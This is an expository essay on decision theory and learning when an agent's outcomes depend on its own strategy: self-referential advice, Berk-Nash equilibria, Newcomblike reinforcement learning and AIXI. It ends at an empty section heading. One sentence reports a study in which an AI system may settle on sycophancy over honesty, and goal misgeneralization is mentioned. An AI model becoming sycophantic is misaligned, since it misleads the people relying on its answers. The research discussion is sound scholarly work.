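Suppose a working engine is worth 25 to your friend and the mechanic costs 5, so hiring the mechanic is worth 20. A failed repair is worth 0. Trying a repair herself is only worthwhile if it has at least a 0.8 (20/25) chance of working. The engine has exactly one of six faults, and each fault has a repair that always fixes it. The real fault is the timing, but she gives that a probability of only 0.00005. She is 90% sure that there is water in the fuel, so draining it looks worth 22.5.

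You tell her that she has at most a one-half chance of fixing the engine herself. Suppose she thinks you mean the plan she had when you spoke. She rules out water in the fuel, but is now 90% sure the air intake is blocked, and plans to clear it. You have to repeat yourself, and her beliefs change as follows.

| Fault | Before | Told once | Told twice | Three times | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
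| Water in the fuel | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked air intake | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hole in the cylinder | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Worn piston rings | 0.0009 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bad spark plug | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Bad timing | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Her best repair falls below 0.8 only after the fourth warning, and she then pays the mechanic. You were right every time, but she applied each warning to a plan that she then dropped.

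On the agent-referential reading, one warning is enough to make her pay, which gets her 20. When she considers draining the fuel, she assumes that water isn't the fault, and when she considers clearing the air intake, she assumes the intake isn't. She therefore gives every repair no chance of working.

This works if she chooses among single options, the only ones Dennis compares in this example, but his framework also allows random strategies. Suppose she tosses a coin and drains the fuel on heads but pays the mechanic on tails. Even if the fault is water, she has only a one-half chance of fixing the engine herself. Your claim is therefore true whatever the fault is, and she learns nothing from it. By her original beliefs, the coin toss is worth $\tfrac12 \times 22.5 + \tfrac12 \times 20 = 21.25$, more than the 20 from paying. Since the fault is really the timing, she would average only 10.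 You can prevent this by telling her that *if* she attempts a repair, it has at most a one-half chance of working. Any attempt is then worth at most 12.5 to her, so paying is best.

On the agent-referential reading, she also believes that whichever repair she chose would be wrong, even though one of the six must be right. Her choice can't affect the fault, so a causal theorist would compare this to choosing baseball to avoid an inherited disease. The belief makes more sense if the warning is about her, because someone who understands engines so badly will probably pick the wrong repair. But the belief is little help if there is no mechanic, since each repair then looks equally hopeless. Repeated warnings about particular plans would be more useful. After four of them, only the spark plug and the timing are left, and if she decides to replace the plug, she can infer from a fifth warning that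 the timing is at fault.

The strategy-referential reading has a different problem, which is that whatever your friend settles on, she would rather do something else. Suppose she settles on paying. She won't attempt a repair, so it is trivially true that she won't fix the engine herself. She therefore learns nothing about the fault, her posterior is the same as her prior, and given that prior she would rather drain the fuel. If she settles on draining the fuel, she rules out water and would rather clear the air intake. If she settles on any other repair, she rules out the corresponding fault and would rather drain the fuel.

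Randomizing between repairs doesn't help either. If she gives no repair a probability above one half, she rules out nothing and prefers to drain the fuel with probability one. If she gives one repair a probability above one half, she rules out the fault it would fix and prefers a different repair with probability one. So no strategy is a best response to the posterior it produces.

One belief would still support paying. If she thinks the spark plug and the timing are equally likely to be at fault, as in the last column of the table, she pays, and your claim about her is true. But she can't reach this belief by conditioning on the claim once she has decided to pay, because the information that would lead her to it is about repairs she no longer plans to attempt.

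Dennis calls such cases "consistent but unreachable posteriors". His example is a bit-guessing game in which the agent may abstain for a payoff of 0.1. The example doesn't support his conclusion, because guessing has an expected payoff of 0.5 even for an agent that thinks both bits are equally likely, so abstaining is never a best response. The engine is a better example of what he has in mind.

### When an optimal agent can believe the claim

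Dennis's Theorem 4 gives two conditions under which some optimal agent can believe the strategy-referential reading of a claim:

1. *Unilateral consistency:* for every strategy, there is at least one world in which the claim holds of it.
2. *Closedness:* if the claim holds for a sequence of strategies and worlds that approaches a limit, it also holds at the limit.

The theorem states that there is then a belief and a strategy such that the strategy is a best response to the belief, and the belief assigns probability 1 to the claim being true of the strategy. This is weaker than a coherent pair, because the belief only has to agree with the claim. The belief may still be false if the adviser is wrong, or is right about the plan but says nothing about everything else.

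The claim "you will cooperate" violates unilateral consistency because, if the agent defects, the claim is false in every world. In the prisoner's dilemma, no optimal agent could believe this claim on the strategy-referential reading, because defecting is always better.

The proof resembles the one for ratifiable strategies. Dennis defines a function that takes a belief and a strategy. It returns every pair made up of a new belief that is certain of the claim about the old strategy, and a new strategy that is a best response to the old belief. The new strategies meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem for the same reasons as before, which leaves the new beliefs to check:

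1. There is always at least one, because unilateral consistency provides a world for it to be certain of.
2. They have no gaps, because if two beliefs are certain of the claim, so is any blend of them.
3. They survive in the limit, because the claim is closed.

The function therefore has a fixed point, which is the belief and strategy Dennis was looking for. He points out that his theorem, together with the claim that the opponents play best responses to the agent's strategy, would imply Nash's theorem on the existence of equilibria in games.

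The proof has a small gap. Dennis's worlds are probability distributions, so there are infinitely many of them even when the only unknown is one bit. Beliefs over these worlds don't form the finite-dimensional space that his version of the argument requires. The proof works if it instead uses the average of the worlds the agent thinks possible, because expected utility depends only on this average, and such averages form a finite-dimensional space.

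Closedness rules out abrupt jumps. Suppose someone tells the agent guessing a bit, "The bit is fixed, and it is the one you are less likely to guess. If you are equally likely to guess either, it is 0." An agent that guesses 0 more than half the time can infer that the bit is 1, so it should always guess 1. Any other agent can infer that the bit is 0, so it should always guess 0. No strategy is therefore a best response to what the claim implies about it. The implied bit is 1 when the agent guesses 0 with probability 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on, but jumps to 0 when the probability is exactly one half.

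If we drop the sentence about ties, there is a solution again. An agent that tosses a fair coin could be facing either bit, so it can give each a probability of one half, which makes tossing the coin a best response. The bit can still be fixed, since the agent only has to be unsure which it is.

### Agents that cannot accept true advice

The theorem guarantees that *some* optimal agent can believe the claim, but a particular agent may be unable to. An example is the earlier claim that the bit is one of the worst for the agent's strategy. On the strategy-referential reading, an optimal agent can believe this only if it guesses by tossing a fair coin and gives each bit a probability of one half. At those odds every strategy is equally good, so an agent that breaks the tie by always guessing 0 is also optimal. For that agent, the claim would imply that the bit is 1, so it would no longer think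 both bits equally likely. Dennis calls this a stubborn agent. It maximises expected utility whatever it believes, yet nobody can truthfully convince it of the claim.

*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar limit for maximin policies, which do as well as possible in the worst case. If the underlying game has a solution, a maximin policy is an optimal response to some belief. But every belief also has an optimal response that doesn't randomise, which may do very badly in the worst case. An agent with the right belief therefore won't necessarily choose the maximin policy.

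On the agent-referential reading, the agent scores each strategy as though it faced the reversing predictor, so it strictly prefers to toss the coin and has no tie to break.

### Contradictory advice that comes true either way

Two advisers can contradict each other and each be right if the agent listens to them. In Dennis's example, an investor can play safe for a payoff of 1, or invest for a payoff of 2 in a good market and 0 in a bad one. She thinks it equally likely that the market is sure to be good, sure to be bad, or good half the time, so she expects a payoff of 1 from either choice. In reality, the market is good half the time.

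Let $g$ be the real probability that the market is good and $r$ the probability that she invests. Dennis's two claims are comparisons of probabilities that simplify to the following:

$$\text{Optimist:}\quad g + r > 1 \qquad\qquad \text{Pessimist:}\quad g + r < 1$$

Suppose she believes the optimist and invests, so $r$ is 1. The optimist's claim is then false only if the market is sure to be bad, so she rules that out. She now thinks the market has a 0.75 chance of being good, which makes investing worth 1.5, so she invests. The optimist was right, since $0.5 + 1$ is more than 1. If she instead believes the pessimist and plays safe, she rules out the possibility that the market is sure to be good. Investing then looks worth only 0.5, so she plays safe, and the pessimist was right too.

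The optimist's advice was true, but it gave the investor a false model. She expects to earn 1.5 on average and will really earn 1. This costs her nothing here because playing safe also pays 1. But if investing paid only 1.8 in a good market, it would be worth 0.9 on average, and she would initially prefer to play safe. The optimist could still convince her to invest, since she would then value investing at 1.35, and the claim would still come true. An adviser can therefore talk her into the worse option without saying anything false.

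Neither claim satisfies the conditions of Theorem 4, because strict inequalities aren't closed. Also, if she plays safe, the optimist can't be right in any market, because $g$ would have to be greater than 1. Each claim still has a solution.

Well-behaved claims can also have several solutions. Suppose an agent must guess a bit, where correctly guessing 0 earns 2 points and correctly guessing 1 earns 1 point, and someone tells it that the world is one of the best for its strategy. This claim satisfies both conditions and leads the agent to treat the bit as though the copying predictor had set it. The agent may settle on either bit under the strategy-referential reading, but it guesses 0 under the agent-referential reading. To get the same result, a strategy-referential agent would need a further rule for choosing the best solution, much like the rule FixDT uses to choose among accurate beliefs.

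### When the two readings agree

Dennis suggests using the agent-referential reading in practice because it isn't circular. He thinks that someone who prefers the strategy-referential reading would usually lose little by this, and his Theorem 5 is meant to show why. It requires a claim that is closed and unilaterally consistent and that doesn't *assist suboptimal strategies*. Let $B(\sigma)$ be what the agent believes about the world if it adopts $\sigma$, and $U(\sigma, B)$ the expected utility of $\sigma$ under belief $B$. A claim assists a suboptimal strategy $\sigma$ if there is another strategy $\sigma'$ such that

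$$U(\sigma, B(\sigma)) < U(\sigma', B(\sigma))$$
$$U(\sigma, B(\sigma')) < U(\sigma', B(\sigma'))$$
$$U(\sigma, B(\sigma)) > U(\sigma', B(\sigma'))$$

So $\sigma'$ is better under either belief, but $\sigma$ does better when each strategy is paired with its own belief. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, $\sigma$ is cooperating and $\sigma'$ is defecting. Defecting is better if the other player cooperates (3 against 2) and if the other player defects (1 against 0), but mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection (2 against 1). Taking one box in Newcomb's problem also fits the definition.

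If the claim gives no such assistance, then by Theorem 5 a strategy chosen on the agent-referential reading is also consistent with the strategy-referential one. Dennis argues by contradiction. Suppose the agent chooses $\sigma$, but $\sigma$ isn't a best response to any belief that agrees with the claim about $\sigma$. Then some $\sigma'$ beats it under all those beliefs. A blend that plays $\sigma'$ with a small probability and $\sigma$ otherwise therefore beats $\sigma$ under the belief that goes with $\sigma$. The blend can't also beat $\sigma$ under the belief that goes with the blend, because then the claim would be assisting $\sigma$. As the probability of $\sigma'$ shrinks to zero, the belief that goes with the blend approaches one that agrees with the claim about $\sigma$, because the claim is closed. Under that belief $\sigma'$ still doesn't beat $\sigma$, which contradicts the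 choice of $\sigma'$.

This argument doesn't cover ties. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma the other player's cooperation is worth 1 to the agent instead of 2. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection then both give the agent 1, so the agent may cooperate on the agent-referential reading. Defecting is still better by 1 whatever the other player does, so no strategy-referential agent would cooperate. The claim doesn't count as assisting cooperation, because the third inequality requires cooperation to be strictly better. Counting ties as assistance would repair the theorem.

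Even the repaired theorem guarantees only that *some* belief would support the agent's choice, not that the agent would reach that belief from its prior. In the engine example, if your friend chooses among single options, she pays under the agent-referential reading, and the belief that the spark plug and the timing are equally likely would support that choice. But conditioning on the strategy-referential claim doesn't lead her to that belief. Dennis's conclusion that the two readings usually have the same effect is therefore too strong for an agent that updates on advice, even in his own main example. The theorem also excludes assistance, so it doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem, the cases that evidential and causal theorists disagree about.

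### Worst-case reasoning as a claim about oneself

Theorem 5 is more useful for the claim that the world is one of the worst for the agent's policy, because such a claim never assists suboptimal strategies. Suppose $\sigma'$ beats $\sigma$ in the world that is worst for $\sigma'$. Then $\sigma$ does no better in its own worst world, so it also has the lower payoff when each strategy faces its own worst world, and the third inequality can't hold.

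On the agent-referential reading, believing this claim amounts to choosing the strategy with the best worst case. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* does the same calculation. It scores each policy by its lowest expected reward over a set of environments and picks the policy with the highest score. The set of environments may depend on the policy.

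Dennis argues that a designer may want an agent to reason this way even if the designer doesn't think the world is hostile. In chess, any opponent simple enough to describe in advance plays badly, so an agent that prepares for that opponent needn't play well. A strategy that is optimal against the worst possible opponent will do well against anyone. Asking for such a strategy is also much easier than describing how every likely opponent plays.

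The claim is less useful if some worlds are hopeless whatever the agent does. Dennis trained agents to solve mazes designed by another program. When that program's goal was to minimize the agent's score, it had an incentive to build mazes with no route to the exit. An unsolvable maze is one of the worst worlds for every strategy, so preparing for it gives the agent no reason to prefer one strategy to another.

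He therefore also used *regret*, the gap between what a strategy earns in a world and what the best strategy would have earned there. An unsolvable maze causes no regret, because no strategy could have done better. In his method, called PAIRED, the maze designer is trained to increase the gap between the agent's score and that of a second agent, which favors mazes that are hard but solvable. In 40% of trials, agents trained this way solved a labyrinth they had never seen, compared with 10% for agents trained against the worst-case designer and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In a second unfamiliar maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. These results support training on regret, but the experiments didn't test whether an agent can take advice about its own plans.

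Later research has focused more on regret than on the theorems. Dennis co-wrote *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024), on the same approach to designing training environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies minimax regret to systems that learn a different goal from the one their designers intended, a problem the thesis had suggested addressing with self-referential claims. No published work seems to apply or rebut Theorem 4 or Theorem 5. Dennis left it to future work to develop versions of standard planning and learning algorithms that could act on a warning like the one about the engine.

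## Learning from outcomes that depend on one's own strategy

Most agents have no adviser to warn them about their plans, so they have to learn from what happens when they act. This usually corrects a false model, because events that are unlikely under the model keep happening. But if what happens depends on the agent's own choices, and none of the models it considers allow for that, the agent can keep revising its beliefs forever without getting closer to the truth.

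### An agent that keeps changing its mind

Suppose an agent repeatedly plays the bit-guessing game against a reversing predictor. The predictor forecasts each individual guess, even when the agent tosses a coin, and is right 80% of the time, so the bit matches the guess with probability 0.2. The agent knows none of this and considers only two models, "bit 0 has probability 0.8" and "bit 1 has probability 0.8". It starts out thinking them equally likely, updates by Bayes' rule, and always guesses the bit that currently seems more likely.

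Each 0 the agent sees multiplies its odds in favour of the first model by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each 1 divides them by 4. On a logarithmic scale, it adds or subtracts $\ln 4$, about 1.39. While the agent guesses 0, the bit is 0 only 20% of the time, so the average change per round is

$$0.2 \ln 4 - 0.8 \ln 4 = -0.6 \ln 4 \approx -0.83$$

While it guesses 1, the average change is +0.83. The evidence therefore tends to count against whichever model the agent is acting on, so the agent keeps switching between the two models forever. In the long run, its rounds divide as follows.

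| Credence in the model it acts on | Share of rounds | Payoff it expects | Payoff it gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 46.9% | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| 0.94 | 11.7% | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| Higher | 3.9% | 0.79 | 0.2 |

The agent expects to earn about 0.63 per round on average, and never less than 0.5, but it earns 0.2. No other way of guessing would earn more against this predictor. If the agent could sit out a round for a payoff of 0.4, it should always do so, but it never would because it always expects at least 0.5 from guessing.

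The agent has plenty of evidence that something is wrong. After 100 rounds, there is about a 75% chance that it has seen exactly fifty 0s and fifty 1s. If the first model were true, the probability of fifty or fewer 0s would be about 1 in 47 billion, and fifty or fewer 1s would be just as unlikely under the second. But Bayes' rule only compares the two models with each other, and both fit the data equally badly. Even an agent that rejected both models and decided the bit was a fair coin would expect 0.5 and earn 0.2. To find the mistake, it would have to check whether the bits are related to its guesses.

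### A firm that can't settle on a price

Economists have known about such cycles since 1991, when Nyarko's *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* described a monopolist that has a wrong model of demand and never stops changing its price. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses a similar firm, which underestimates how much a higher price reduces sales.

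Suppose the firm thinks that raising the price by \$1 loses it one sale, when it really loses two. The firm is also unsure how strong demand is. Its high-demand model predicts sales of 12 minus the price, and its low-demand model predicts 8 minus the price. Actual sales average 15 minus twice the price. The firm has no costs, so the best price is \$6 under the first model and \$4 under the second.

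| Price | Sales if demand is high | Sales if demand is low | Actual average sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$6 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| \$4 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

At \$6 the firm sells 3 units, which is closer to the low-demand prediction, so it cuts the price to \$4. It then sells 7 units, which is closer to the high-demand prediction, so it raises the price again.

The firm in Dai and colleagues' paper uses *Thompson sampling*, which means that in each period it picks a model at random, according to its current credences, and acts as if that model were true. They prove that when two models recommend different actions, there are three possibilities (leaving aside ties):

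- *Self-confirming:* each model gains support when the agent acts on it. The agent ends up certain of one of them, and early luck determines which.
- *Uniform dominance:* one model fits better whatever the agent does, and the agent ends up certain of it.
- *Self-defeating:* each model loses support when the agent acts on it. The agent's credences never settle, although the share of time they spend at each level does.

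The firm above is in the self-defeating case. It charges each price about half the time and takes in \$23 on average, compared with \$28 if it stayed at \$4. A firm that *over*estimates the effect of its price can't end up in this cycle, but it may settle permanently on the wrong price. The bit-guessing agent is also in the self-defeating case, but it would be in the self-confirming case if the predictor copied its guesses 80% of the time instead of reversing them.

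### Berk-Nash equilibrium

If all of an agent's models are false, we can still ask which of them fits its experience best. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, build an equilibrium concept on this idea. Let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the true probability of outcome $y$ when the agent does $x$, let $Q_\theta(y \mid x)$ be its probability under model $\theta$, and let $\sigma(x)$ be the probability with which the agent does $x$. For a single agent, the misfit of a model is

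$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x) \sum_y Q(y \mid x) \ln \frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The outer sum weights it by how often the agent does each thing, so a model loses nothing for being wrong about actions the agent never takes. A strategy $\sigma$ is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if there is a belief about the models such that

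1. $\sigma$ is a best response to the belief, and
2. the belief gives positive probability only to models with the lowest $K(\sigma,\theta)$.

The second condition describes the long-run result of Bayesian updating. If the agent keeps playing $\sigma$ for $t$ rounds, its odds in favour of $\theta_1$ over $\theta_2$ change by a factor of roughly $e^{t(K(\sigma,\theta_2) - K(\sigma,\theta_1))}$, so the probability of the model that fits worse tends to zero.

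In the bit-guessing example, each model is exactly right when the agent makes the guess that looks worse under that model. "Bit 0 has probability 0.8", for instance, is true whenever the agent guesses 1. If the agent guesses 0 with probability $q$, the misfit of this model is therefore $0.83q$, and that of the other is $0.83(1-q)$. When $q$ is above one half, the other model fits better and the agent would rather guess 1; the reverse holds when $q$ is below one half. At exactly one half, the models fit equally well, so the agent can give each a probability of one half, and it then has no reason to prefer either guess.

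Guessing by tossing a fair coin is therefore the only Berk-Nash equilibrium. The belief is the best available given the strategy, and the strategy is a best response to the belief. But the agent still earns 0.2 while expecting to earn 0.5, so a Berk-Nash equilibrium is weaker than a coherent pair, which requires the model to be true.

Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a monopolist that can charge 2 or 10. It sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. It assumes that sales are $a - bx$ at price $x$, but only considers values of $a$ from 33 to 40 and $b$ from 3 to 3.5. The true values are 42 and 4.

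If the monopolist always charges 2, the model that fits best has $a = 40$ and $b = 3$. In this model, a price of 10 would bring in 100 instead of the current 68, so the monopolist raises its price. If it always charges 10, it brings in 20, and every model that fits implies that a price of 2 would bring in more than 50, so it lowers its price. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other one, believing that $a$ is 40 and $b$ is 10/3. Both prices then seem to bring in 66.67, but they actually bring in 68 and 20. The average of these, weighted by how often the monopolist charges each price, is also 66.67. Unlike the agent guessing bits, the monopolist earns what it expects on average, so it would discover its mistake only by looking at the revenue from each price separately.

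Esponda and Pouzo prove that a Berk-Nash equilibrium exists if there are finitely many actions and outcomes and the models meet some mild conditions. The proof that ratifiable strategies exist doesn't carry over, because it requires any blend of two best responses to be a best response too. Here, two strategies may be best responses to different beliefs that fit equally well, and a blend of them may not be a best response to any such belief. Esponda and Pouzo therefore add small random shocks to the payoffs and look for a fixed point among beliefs instead of strategies.

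The agents in this theory never suspect that all their models are wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that only the outside analyst considers that possibility. The theory predicts what such agents will do without implying that anyone should reason as they do.

### Does learning lead to an equilibrium?

Esponda and Pouzo showed that *if* their agents' behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The agent guessing bits never settles in this sense, because it always makes a definite guess and keeps changing it.

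Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, studied how often the agent has taken each action. After enough rounds, these frequencies determine which models fit best. That determines the agent's next action, which changes the frequencies again. For example, if the agent has guessed 0 in more than half of its rounds, the second model fits better, and the agent guesses 1 until it has made both guesses equally often. The share of 0s therefore converges to one half, even though the agent never chooses at random. They found the same pattern in some of Nyarko's examples, where the price never settles but the frequency of each price does. In other examples, the frequencies do not converge either.

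Whether an agent cycles can depend on how many models it considers. Suppose the firm that underestimated the effect of its price considers every possible strength of demand, not just two. It can then settle on a price of \$5, believing that sales are 10 minus the price. It expects to sell 5 units, and it does. Dai and colleagues note that this kind of mistake leads to a stable equilibrium when the firm can choose from a continuous range of models and maximises expected profit, but to endless switching when it has two models and uses Thompson sampling. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) had already proved convergence for continuous problems in which a single number summarises the agent's beliefs.

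In the labour market model of *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025), beliefs are certain to converge to a locally stable Berk-Nash equilibrium, and each such equilibrium has some chance of being reached. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) gives methods for finding equilibria when the agent's actions also affect its future situation. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models an AI system that learns whether to be honest or sycophantic. Depending on how well each behaviour seems to work, the system may settle only on honesty, only on sycophancy, or on either one, or it may alternate between them.

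### False beliefs that nothing tests

The firm correctly predicts its sales at \$5 but is wrong about what it would sell at any other price. The best price is \$3.75, which would bring in about \$28 instead of \$25. As long as the firm stays at \$5, nothing it sees will contradict its beliefs.

An agent can also get stuck like this when it has considered the true model all along. In *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022) imagine a woman who repeatedly bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The urn holds 45 black balls, 35 green and 10 yellow, but she knows only that there are 90 in total. After each draw, she learns only whether she won. If she keeps betting on green, she wins about 39% of the time and eventually becomes certain that 35 of the balls are green, but she learns nothing about how the other 55 divide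 into black and yellow. If she assumes an even split, she expects black to win only 31% of the time, so she sticks with green, even though black would win 50% of the time.

She is in a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a concept that Battigalli and colleagues trace to work by Battigalli in 1987 and by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in 1993. It has two conditions:

1. *Confirmed beliefs:* the agent gives positive probability only to models that predict what it actually observes when it acts as it does.
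2. *Subjective best reply:* its action is a best response to those beliefs.

The first condition is stricter than the one for a Berk-Nash equilibrium, because the models must match the observations exactly, not just better than rival models do. But it doesn't restrict beliefs about actions the agent never tries. According to Esponda and Pouzo, any Berk-Nash equilibrium is also a self-confirming equilibrium if one of the agent's models is exactly right. If the agent's observations also leave no doubt about what other actions would lead to, its beliefs are correct, and in a game with several such players the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

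Battigalli and colleagues are mainly interested in monetary policy. In the 1970s, American policymakers disagreed about whether a central bank could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. A bank that keeps the same policy can learn how inflation and unemployment have moved together, but not what would happen if it changed the policy. It might believe in a trade-off that doesn't exist and keep inflation too high. Unemployment would then be what it expected, so it would see no reason to reconsider. A bank could also keep inflation at zero because it wrongly thinks there is no trade-off.

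### When does experimenting help?

The obvious remedy is to try other actions. The woman with the urn could bet on black a few hundred times, discover that it wins half the time, and switch to it permanently. But a short experiment might mislead her. If she tried black only ten times, she would win three times or fewer with probability 0.17, and might conclude that green is better. A patient agent experiments more, but the value of experimenting still disappears as the agent becomes confident. Battigalli and colleagues don't think experiments are an easy solution for the central bank either, because experimenting with a whole economy could be extremely expensive and a small trial may reveal little about what the full policy would do.

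Experiments also help only if the agent has a model that can explain the results. The agent guessing bits already tries both guesses equally often, but it learns nothing from this because the bit doesn't depend on the guess in either of its models. Esponda and Pouzo make the general point that when all of an agent's models are wrong, its beliefs can stay wrong however much it experiments.

A further problem arises if the world responds to the agent's strategy and not just to its individual actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that tests self-driving cars by having them drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the cars the same on both. Suppose the test shows that careful driving prevents enough accidents to be worth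 the longer journeys. Once the company makes all its cars drive carefully, other drivers find out and start cutting them off. Journeys then take much longer than in the test, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The test measured the effects of careful driving when other drivers didn't expect it, so it didn't show how well careful driving would work as a strategy.

### Learners that only keep track of rewards

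Bell and colleagues study this problem in *Newcomblike decision processes*. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the next state and the reward depend on the current state $s$ and the action $a$. In a Newcomblike decision process, they also depend on the policy $\pi$, the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. The transition function becomes $T(s,a,\pi)$ and the reward function becomes $R(s,a,s',\pi)$, where $s'$ is the next state.

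Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which have no model of how the world works. Such an agent estimates the reward that follows each action in each state, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally explores. They prove that if the agent's policy settles, it settles on a ratifiable one. The theorem requires that the agent eventually takes the action with the highest estimate almost all the time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If the policy it was settling on included an inferior action, the agent would eventually estimate a lower reward for that action than for another, and would stop taking it.

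In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box is worth 5 and a full opaque box is worth 10. The predictor knows the probability $x$ with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. Taking one box is then worth $10x$ and taking both is worth $10x + 5$. The whole policy is worth

$$x \cdot 10x + (1-x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x$$

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But whatever $x$ is, the agent's estimates favour taking both by 5, so it can only settle on taking both, which earns 5. Exploring makes things worse here. An agent that never explored could keep taking one box and earning 10. If it explores, it occasionally takes both boxes when the predictor expects it to take one, usually gets 15, and wrongly concludes that taking both is the better policy.

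This result depends on what the predictor responds to. If it instead forecasts each individual choice, including random ones, with a fixed accuracy, then the reward depends only on the action and the problem is ordinary. The same learner would learn that it does better by taking one box. Likewise, a value-based learner in the bit-guessing example would learn that both guesses give a reward of 0.2 and that sitting out gives 0.4, so it would sit out, whereas the agent with two models never does.

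Learners don't always reach a ratifiable policy, even when one exists. In Death in Damascus without the travel cost, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half. An agent that always takes the action that looks best, except for a small chance $\varepsilon$ of exploring, can't do this, so its policy never settles. Bell and colleagues also show that if the frequencies of such an agent's actions settle as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, every action it keeps taking must give the same reward when the agent takes it all the time. In this problem, that reward is 0 for both cities. The agent keeps switching between them and dies almost every time, although it would survive half the time if it chose by tossing a coin.

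Agents that vary their probabilities more smoothly do better. Bell and colleagues tested one in a version of the problem where meeting Death in Aleppo is only half as bad, so that going there with probability 2/3 is both ratifiable and optimal. The agent reliably learned this policy, provided it became decisive slowly enough. But they constructed another problem, with three actions, in which this kind of agent almost surely never settles on a policy. The only ratifiable policy there is to choose each action with equal probability, and whenever the agent gets close to it, what it learns pushes it away, as happened with the heater at 0.5.

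They suspect that the same is true of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent. They found that agents kept switching from one move to another in simulations, but have no proof that this goes on forever. Never settling may be an advantage in this game. Playing all three moves equally often is ratifiable but worth −3 on average, while an agent that plays the same move for a long time mostly draws, so its payoff is close to 0.

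A learner could avoid these problems by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions. It would then find that always taking one box is worth 10. Bell and colleagues mention this approach but say they don't yet know how practical it is. There are many more policies to try than actions.

### Expecting to play badly later

An agent can also be wrong about its own future choices. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that this happens when a program that predicts behaviour is used as an agent. The program has learned from records of many players, and it acts by predicting what a player who ends up winning would do next, then doing that.

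In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. The program learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond pick two more, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. The program therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. But when it starts with a diamond, it always picks two more and wins. It usually avoids the better opening because most of the players it learned from didn't follow a first diamond with two more. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*.

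Here, the program does improve by learning from its own games. After one round of retraining on the games it won, it starts with a diamond half the time, then two thirds of the time, then four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in the limit, as long as the program initially gives every action some probability. This works because the new records show what the program itself does after a diamond, which it can represent. Douglas and colleagues also trained a small model on noughts and crosses against a random opponent. When the model went first, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a draw as half a win.

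They didn't test large language models. The usual methods for turning a language model into an assistant already involve training it on its own outputs, so their result mainly concerns models that have only learned to predict.

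## Models large enough to contain the agent

The agent guessing bits went wrong because neither of its two models let the bit depend on its guess. It might have done better with more models, ideally enough that the true one had to be among them. A learning problem is *realizable* if the true world is among the models the agent considers, and most guarantees that a learner will find the truth assume this.

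AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, takes this approach about as far as it can go. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Let $K(\nu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment $\nu$. If AIXI takes the actions $a_{1:t}$ in the first $t$ rounds, its forecast for the observations and rewards $e_{1:t}$ is

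$$\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})$$

It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under this mixture, looking ahead over all later rounds. Each additional bit of program length halves an environment's starting weight, but no environment in the class starts at zero, so evidence can still favour a complicated one.

An agent this thorough can't itself be a computer program. Suppose a program could compute the mixture's forecasts for a sequence of bits. A slightly longer program could run it and always print the bit with the lower forecast probability. The resulting sequence is computable, so it has some positive weight in the mixture, say 1/1000. The mixture must therefore give the first ten bits a probability of at least 1/1000. But it gave each of those bits a probability of at most one half, so the probability of all ten is at most 1/1024.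 These bounds contradict each other, so no program can compute the forecasts.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why AIXI is not guaranteed to learn to predict a world that contains a second AIXI. AIXI's class consists of everything that a program can approximate from below. This includes the mixture that AIXI uses to make forecasts, but it doesn't include AIXI's choices, so a world with a second AIXI is outside the class. AIXI relies on a model in which nothing else is as powerful as it is, and this model becomes false when another agent adopts AIXI's strategy.

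### Learning to predict other players

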